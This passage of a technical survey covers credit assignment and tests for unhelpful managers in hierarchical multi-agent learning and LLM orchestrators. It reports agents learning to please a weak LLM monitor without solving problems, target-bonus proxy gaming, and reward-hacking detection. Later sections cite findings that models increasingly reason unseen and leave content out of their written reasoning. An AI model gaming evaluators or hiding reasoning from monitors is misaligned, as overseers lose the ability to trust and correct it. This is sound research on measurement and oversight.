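*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the manager's advantage as the reward for the level below. In a two-level team, each worker receives the advantage for its own target, divided evenly over the steps the target lasted. As with reward hiding, the worker never receives the task reward directly. With three levels, the middle managers get a share of the top manager's advantage plus the task reward their workers earned.

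In one test, ten agents forage on a grid. An agent can consume resources for an immediate reward or deliver them to a fixed place, which keeps the episode going and can earn more in the end. The researchers varied what the workers received.

| Workers' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1,467 ± 183 | 1,221 ± 138 | 1,168 ± 155 |
| Manager's advantage plus task reward | 1,682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
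| Task reward only | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

On the hard version, giving the workers any task reward made them settle for the immediate reward. In a second test, where robots explored an area, the three schemes did about equally well. But removing the middle managers' local task reward cut the return with seven robots from 121 to 67, because the managers no longer got feedback on which of their targets had worked.

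The paper proves that each level's reward agrees with the overall task if the other levels stay fixed while that level learns and, for the lower levels, if later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones. In practice all the levels learn together, so the first condition doesn't hold.

The scheme helps less with an idle manager. The top manager still receives the average task reward of the workers below it, whether or not its targets helped them. If the workers would have done just as well without targets, the manager's advantage is about zero on average, and the workers are learning from noise.

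### A weak monitor and three credit rules

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Park, tested credit rules with a reward that, unlike $R$ so far, was not worth maximising. Three language-model agents discussed a programming problem in a group chat and submitted code. A smaller model, the monitor, read the chat and the code and gave a score between 0 and 1, which was the only reward. It never saw the tests that showed whether the code worked.

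Park compared three ways of assigning the monitor's score to agents. Under joint credit, every agent received the full score. Under per-agent credit, the monitor also graded each agent separately. Under counterfactual credit, each agent received the monitor's score minus the score the team got when Park's system resampled that agent's contribution and left the others' unchanged. Park trained each team five times from different random seeds and tested it on 50 new problems. The over-reward gap is the monitor's score minus the share of problems solved.

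| Credit rule | Problems solved | Monitor's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Joint | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Per-agent | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The teams with joint and per-agent credit scored higher with the monitor but solved fewer problems than the team with counterfactual credit. The difference in the gap is large compared with the standard errors shown. The difference in problems solved is less certain, because counterfactual and joint credit differ by only about one and a half standard errors.

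It isn't clear why the counterfactual rule helped. If the counterfactual score were subtracted as a baseline, the agents would on average learn the same thing as under joint credit, including how to please the monitor. In Park's report, however, the team's advantage is multiplied by the credit. Taken literally, this means that training reinforces what an agent did when it lowered the score in a below-average episode, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The rule may also have weakened the pressure to please the monitor by making many updates small. The agents still learned, since the share of training problems solved rose by 0.13, compared with 0.15 under joint credit.

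Park also looked for free riders by replacing one trained agent with the original, untrained model. The monitor's score changed by no more than 0.03 in any team. Park took this as a sign of little free-riding, but replacing an idle agent would also leave the score unchanged. The probe shows only that no team relied heavily on what one agent had learned.

The experiment used one pair of models and one kind of task, and the counterfactual rule needed three extra monitor scores per episode. The agents were also peers, with no manager to name targets, so the result may not hold in a hierarchy.

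### When the reward itself is wrong

A difference reward equals the manager's marginal effect on $R$, whatever $R$ measures. Suppose $R$ on the grid includes a target bonus of 1. Naming A then yields 2.8, naming C yields 2.6, and naming nothing yields 1.9, because there is no target to clear. The difference rewards are +0.9 for A and +0.7 for C, so the manager still does better by naming A. The designer has to leave the bonus out of $R$ before taking the difference.

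Park's monitor is harder to correct. It gave code that failed the tests an average score of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 it gave code that passed. Its written comments often praised the team's discussion. If a manager told its workers to explain their code more confidently, and this raised the monitor's score from 0.6 to 0.8 without fixing any bugs, the manager would receive a difference reward of +0.2. The comparison would be accurate, because the manager did cause the higher score. Park's system already ran the tests and recorded the results, so the simplest remedy would be to include those results in the reward.

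## Measurements that reveal an unhelpful manager

On the three-position grid, the worker clears its target 90% of the time when the manager names A and 50% of the time when it names C, although naming C is better for the team. The worker's success rate is therefore a misleading measure of the manager, but it is also much quicker to measure.

A common rule of thumb treats a difference between two averages as real once it exceeds two standard errors. For a true difference $\delta$, this takes about

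$$n = \frac{4(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

episodes in each condition, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of a single episode's result. A yes-or-no result with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the two target success rates have variances of 0.09 and 0.25, and $n = 4 \times 0.34 / 0.16$, or about 9.

For team reward, if the worker clears each position independently, the variances of the three positions add up to 0.27 when the manager names A and 0.57 when it names C. Mean team reward differs by only 0.2, so $n = 4 \times 0.84 / 0.04 = 84$. A designer can therefore have convincing evidence for the wrong manager after 9 episodes with each, but needs 84 with each to detect that the other manager is better. Both numbers are low, because with exactly $n$ episodes the measured difference falls short of two standard errors about half the time. Reaching two standard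 errors four times out of five takes roughly twice as many episodes.

Some methods penalise the manager during training when the worker misses a target, as in the subgoal testing of *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017). This catches a manager that sets targets the worker can't reach, but not one that picks places the worker was going to anyway, because the worker usually reaches those.

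Success rates also mean little when they are calculated from edited training records. *HILONet*, for example, replaces a missed target with the state the worker reached, so the true rate has to be calculated from the records before that replacement.

### Removing the targets

The most direct test is to run the trained team on a set of maps, run the same worker on the same maps without targets, and compare the average team rewards. If the manager always names A, both averages are 1.9. If it always names C, the average is 2.1 with targets and 1.9 without them, and the test needs the 84 episodes per condition calculated above.

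Using the same random numbers in both runs lowers the variance of the difference from 0.84 to 0.42, so 42 pairs are enough. Detecting an idle manager takes even fewer. When the manager names C, the two runs agree at all three positions only 49% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.6$), so five identical pairs in a row would occur less than 3% of the time. Sharing random numbers works only while the two runs follow the same sequence of events. Once the worker takes a different path, the same numbers apply to different events and less of the random variation cancels.

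Teams of language models are more expensive to test, and a right-or-wrong answer carries little information. Telling a 70% success rate from a 60% one takes about 180 questions per condition, and telling 78% from 76% takes about 3,500, so gains of a point or two on a 500-question benchmark are hard to interpret. Giving both versions of the team the same questions reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard for both.

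The difficult part is deciding what "no target" should mean. In HIRO a target is a desired change in the robot's position and posture, so a target of all zeros is an order to stay put. A worker that obeys it will stand still, and its manager will look indispensable. Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about individual actions. An agent that does nothing while an enemy approaches still affects whether it survives, so doing nothing is not a neutral baseline. They define the effect of an action $a$ in state $s$ as

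$$e_c(s,a) = e_t(s,a) - \operatorname{mode}_{a_i}\, e_t(s,a_i),$$

where $e_t$ is the total change in the environment after an action, and the mode is the change that occurs most often across all the available actions.

On the grid, naming A, B or nothing leads to 1.9, and only naming C leads to 2.1. The usual outcome is therefore 1.9, and C gets the right credit of +0.2. The rule would work less well on a map where most targets sent the worker on a pointless detour, because the usual outcome would be bad. Corcoll and Vicente also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and they use a neural network to predict the outcomes they can't observe.

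The test also overstates the manager's contribution when the worker has come to depend on orders, because a missing target is then an unfamiliar input. Park's probe, which replaced one trained agent with its original untrained version, is a related test with a similar ambiguity.

The removal test measures whether the manager's current targets help, but not whether better ones were available. A manager that names target A, which the worker would have pursued anyway, scores zero whether target C would have been better or worse.

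### Random and swapped targets

Replacing the manager's targets with random ones avoids giving the worker unfamiliar input, because the targets are still of the usual kind. On the grid, a manager that always names C beats random choices among A, B and C by only 0.13.

Detecting this smaller gap takes about 214 episodes per condition, mainly because the random targets include the good one. The designer can also use the random episodes to learn what each target does. After 252 of them, there are about 84 for each position, which is enough to find that C beats A and that the manager has been missing something. Bad targets among the random ones can make an idle manager look helpful, as with the distant position D earlier.

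Comparing episodes in an existing log, instead of running the experiment, can show an uplift that the manager didn't cause. Suppose that half the maps have a gap in the wall, which the manager can see but the log doesn't record. The manager names C when there is a gap and not otherwise. The worker ignores its targets, so the true uplift is zero, but it clears C half the time when there is a gap and 10% of the time when there isn't. In the log, the worker clears C in 50% of the episodes where the manager named it and in 10% of the others, an apparent uplift of 0.4.

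Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain when a log can mislead in this way. An agent that learns from its own exploration has access to everything that influenced its choices, so no hidden factor can affect both the choice and the reward, and the average reward that follows an action is also the reward the action causes. An outside observer may not have access to all of these influences. In their example, a coach doesn't know that a player is injured, and the injury affects both whether the player shoots and whether the shot goes in.

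So a log should store everything the manager observed. That still wouldn't be enough in the example, because the manager always names C when there is a gap, so the log contains no episode in which it saw a gap and named something else. Choosing targets at random would produce such episodes.

Schulte and Poupart also distinguish the question "What if the manager had named C?" from "The team cleared only one block. What if the manager had named C?" An agent learning from its own experience can answer the first using ordinary averages. The second depends on what can be inferred about that episode's luck from its known result, and answering it also requires a causal model. Rerunning the episode in a simulator with the same random numbers provides one.

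A designer can also swap targets, giving the worker on one map the target that the manager chose for another. This keeps the mix of targets the same but breaks the link between target and map. Suppose the wall protects C on half the maps and B on the other half, and that naming the protected block is worth 0.2. A manager that always names the protected block averages 2.1. After random swaps, the worker gets the protected block as its target only half the time, and the average drops to 2.0. A manager that always names C averages 2.0 before and after. The swap correctly shows that this manager doesn't adapt to the map, but someone could easily conclude that it doesn't help, when it adds 0.2 on half the maps.

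With language models, the equivalent is to swap briefs between similar questions, or to replace a specific brief with a generic one, as COLLATOR does during training. Swapping briefs between unrelated questions would show very little, because a subagent given instructions about the wrong company will fail even if the right instructions would have added little to the user's own question.

### Measuring uplift at each position

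If 84 episodes per condition is too many, the designer can look only at the position the manager names. The worker clears C 10% of the time without a target and 50% of the time when told to, and this difference takes about 9 episodes per condition to detect. (The formula is optimistic for such small samples. Typical results would be one clearance in nine against four or five, which an exact test wouldn't accept as conclusive, so about 20 is more realistic.)

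The test needs fewer runs because it leaves out A and B, where luck adds noise. But this means it misses what the team loses at A and B by making the detour to C.

| What changes when the manager names C | Difference | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearing C | +0.4 | 9 |
| Chance of clearing A | −0.1 | 100 |
| Number cleared out of A and B | −0.2 | 50 |
| Number cleared out of all three | +0.2 | 84 |

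The quick test gives the right answer here, though it exaggerates the effect, but it gives the wrong answer in the version of the grid where detours seldom succeed. Detecting the small gain at C takes about 100 episodes per condition, and detecting the team's loss takes about 300. Someone who stopped after 100 would have good evidence that the worker responds to the target, but might mistake it for evidence that the manager helps.

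Measuring the change at every position and adding up the results solves this, but the sum equals the difference in team reward and has the same noise. A sensible compromise is to use the test that takes less compute to find positions where naming has an effect, then measure team reward only for those. On a large grid, some of these may be false positives, because about five of every 100 positions where naming has no effect will still differ by more than two standard errors.

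The length of the episode also affects the measured uplift. If counting stops early, a target that only changes the order in which the worker clears the blocks will appear to help.

### Trying a weaker worker

A manager may look idle because its worker is too good to need help. To check, the designer keeps the manager, replaces the worker with a weaker one and measures team reward with and without the manager's targets. The designer needs both measurements because a weaker worker lowers team reward under any manager.

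With the cheaper worker described earlier, the team earns 0.6 more when the manager names B than when it names A or nothing. Detecting a gap that size takes only about 8 episodes per condition, so this can be one of the quickest tests. If the manager switches to B, its earlier idleness was harmless, but if it keeps naming A, the team has no protection against a change of worker.

A bad result has other possible explanations, though. The manager may be unable to observe that the worker has changed, in which case it lacks information rather than judgement. Or the new worker may not understand the targets, which would make even an excellent manager appear useless. Forcing the manager to name B tests whether the worker understands the targets, because if the worker's chance of clearing B doesn't rise, the manager's choice isn't at fault. For an orchestrator, the obvious weaker worker is a smaller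 language model, which may also be worse at following a complicated brief.

### Overlap with the worker's own path

Measuring the remaining signals doesn't require changing the manager's targets. They take less work to collect, but none of them can establish by itself that a manager helps.

Overlap is the chance that the unguided worker would have cleared the position the manager named. If $\pi(g)$ is the probability that the manager names $g$ and $p_0(g)$ is the unguided worker's chance of clearing it, then

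$$\text{overlap} = \sum_g \pi(g)\, p_0(g).$$

This is 0.9 for a manager that always names A and 0.1 for one that always names C. Estimating $p_0$ requires some episodes without targets, but the same episodes can be reused for every manager that works with that worker.

High overlap limits the uplift on the target itself, but naming a target can also help elsewhere. If the worker already clears A 90% of the time, naming A can raise that rate by at most 0.1. Suppose, though, that an unguided worker sometimes wavers between A and B, and that naming A stops the wavering, so that it clears both every time. The team then gains 0.2 from a target with an overlap of 0.9. Low overlap isn't reliable evidence that a manager helps, either. A manager that sends the worker to the useless, distant position D would reduce the team's reward despite having very low overlap. Overlap is good for choosing which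 managers to test first.

### How far the target changes the worker's actions

A target that doesn't alter the worker's actions can't help. To measure the alteration, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_u P(u) \log_2 \frac{P(u)}{Q(u)}.$$

Let $\pi_w(u \mid s, g)$ be the probability that the worker takes action $u$ in state $s$ with target $g$, and let $\bar\pi_w(u \mid s)$ be the average of these probabilities over the targets the manager might name. The conditional mutual information between action and target is

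$$I(U; G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_s \sum_g \pi(g \mid s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_w(\cdot \mid s, g) \,\|\, \bar\pi_w(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Suppose the worker comes to a fork and turns towards the wall 90% of the time if its target is C, and 10% of the time if its target is A or it has none. When the manager names A and C equally often, the mutual information between the target and the turn is 0.53 bits. It drops to 0.12 bits when the manager names C only 5% of the time, and to zero when the manager never names C, although the worker would still respond to each target as before. A low value can therefore mean either that the worker ignores its targets or that the manager never varies them.

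Measuring the divergence between the worker's action distributions under target C and under no target avoids the problem, because it is 2.5 bits however often the manager names C. This requires no new episodes, only a few extra passes through the worker's network at states already in the log. If the divergence is zero for every target in a wide sample of states, the manager almost certainly makes no difference.

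Researchers who study how agents learn to communicate have had the same problems. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages relate to what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change another agent's behaviour. Most of the measures it reviews detect only signalling. The researchers trained pairs of agents on simple payoff games with a message channel and found cases where an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of how the agents learned. Similarly, the manager that always names the worker's next stop sets targets that carry accurate information the worker doesn't use.

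Lowe and colleagues also show why the formula has to take the state into account. In their example, one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always picks the best reply, but the payoffs change at random, so the best reply to a given move varies. Averaged over all the games, the second agent's actions look unrelated to the messages, even though it relies on them completely. Instantaneous coordination, a measure that takes this kind of average, would miss that reliance.

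Their own measure, the causal influence of communication, is how much the other agent's action probabilities change when the message changes and the situation stays fixed. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that only a high value of this measure is both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. However, the one-step version of the algorithm weights each message by how often the sender would send it, so a manager that always names A would score zero with even the most obedient worker.

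A manager can also influence its worker without helping the team. If the worker obeys an order to go to D as readily as an order to go to C, both orders change its actions by 2.5 bits, but the order to go to C raises the team's reward to 2.1 and the order to go to D lowers it to 1.0. The attention-blocking test on ReMA can't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence either. Lowe and colleagues report that Jaques and colleagues used causal influence as an additional reward and that their agents did better in several multi-agent settings. Such a reward would give the manager a reason to stop naming A, but it would favor D as much as C, so the team's reward would have to be large enough to make the manager choose C.

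### Difficulty, variety and trends in training

A designer can also track how difficult the targets are during training, measured simply by their distance and how often the unguided worker reaches them. Targets that keep getting easier may be a sign of an unhelpful manager, but the manager may also be learning that hard targets aren't worth the time.

The variety of a manager's choices is even less informative about whether it helps its workers. Variety is usually measured by entropy, which is zero for a manager that always names the same position and one bit for a manager that splits its choices equally between two. Entropy is therefore zero whether a manager always names A or always names C, and a manager that switches equally between A and B scores one bit without helping any worker. Lowe and colleagues likewise conclude that the entropy of an agent's messages does not measure signalling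 or listening.

A rise in target success while team reward stays flat is more informative, and a target bonus would produce this pattern. Suppose a manager names A and C equally often at first and gradually comes to name A every time. Target success rises from 70% to 90%, which can be detected with about 30 episodes from each period. Team reward falls from 2.0 to 1.9, but detecting that takes about 280 episodes from each period. The log will therefore show a clear rise in target success long before the fall in team reward is visible.

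The same pattern can appear without proxy gaming, because early in training a worker may get better at reaching targets before the manager has learned which targets are worth reaching. Testing the worker on a fixed list of targets helps distinguish the two explanations. Its success rate on the list should rise if the worker is improving and stay about the same if only the manager's choices have changed.

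### Testing the reward for gaming

The designer can also test the evaluator, which is whatever produces the score. In an evaluator stress test, the designer changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the score moves. If the evaluator is a language model, the designer could reformat a report without changing its content. A large change in the score means that the model is rewarding presentation, which agents trained on its scores may learn to exploit. The test only works if the edits don't change the report's quality, since a rewrite that accidentally clarifies the argument should score higher.

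A version of this test works well for target bonuses. The evaluator takes a recorded episode in which the manager named C and the worker cleared A and B, changes only the recorded target from C to A, and recomputes the manager's reward. With a bonus of 1, the reward rises from 2 to 3 although the worker has cleared no more blocks. With a shared reward alone, it stays at 2. The test needs no new episodes and shows that the manager can gain by matching its targets to the worker's path. It doesn't show that a particular manager has learned to do so, and it won't detect a manager that is idle under a sound reward.

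Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Horcrux*, tried to detect reward hacking from inside a hierarchical model. Their system has a planner that produces goals, a coordinator that distributes them and executors that carry them out, each a small language model in the style of GPT-2. They label a part of the network as reward tampering or specification gaming when its average activity and a detection score both exceed set thresholds. They report that breaking a task into 12 to 25 steps made reward hacking 34% less frequent across four types of failure, and that hacking was most common at about four to eight steps.

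These results are too weak to build on. Although the paper is about embodied agents, Sahoo and Junkin trained on 1,000 examples of human preferences between chatbot replies and tested on 50. Some types of failure had few test examples or none. They chose the thresholds using validation data, and they acknowledge that the link between the number of steps and hacking is only a correlation. The average proxy reward on the test set was −0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.023, so it isn't clear that the model had learned to score well on the proxy. They also didn't test whether the planner's goals improved the results, which is the relevant question for a manager. Changing the goals inside the model and seeing how the executors respond would be closer to the removal and swap tests.

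### What an orchestrator's records add

Unlike a robot's manager, an orchestrator leaves a written log of its delegation. If the log shows that no later agent opened a subagent's report, the report can't have improved the answer. The log also shows when a brief only repeated the user's question and when several subagents received the same job. But a report quoted in the final answer wasn't necessarily needed, since the orchestrator might already have known the fact.

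An orchestrator's stated reasons are useful mainly as suggestions for what to test. Suppose it writes that it split a search by country because local newspapers would cover different events. The designer can rerun the task with one general brief and see whether the answer misses those events. Without the rerun, the explanation is plausible but untested. It might be wrong even if it is sincere, because the orchestrator hasn't seen what would have happened with the general brief.

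Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence of how a model reached its decision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make this possible were weakening in the models AISI had tested before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

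One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested that ability only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

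OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also reports that models that predict text better before any further training are better at reasoning without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

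This work is relevant to idle managers, although none of it was about them, because choosing whom to brief, and about what, is probably easier than a 40-minute maths problem, so an orchestrator may choose without writing down why. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. An unnecessary brief is often such a case, because the brief itself looks normal. Removing or replacing the brief works just as well on a model that writes no reasoning.

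### Telling the four managers apart

The indifferent, forecaster, hands-off and stuck managers all name A, and several of the signals are the same for all four. Making each one name C separates the indifferent and hands-off managers from the other two. The team's results still don't distinguish the forecaster from the stuck manager, so telling them apart requires checking the manager's own reward.

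| Signal | Indifferent | Forecaster | Hands-off | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target success | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Overlap with the unguided worker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change in team reward when the designer removes the targets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the worker's actions change if the target changes from A to C? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change in the chance of clearing C when the manager has to name it | 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
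| Change in team reward when the manager has to name C | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Change in the manager's own reward when it has to name C | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Change in the manager's reward when a recorded target changes from a missed block to a cleared one | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
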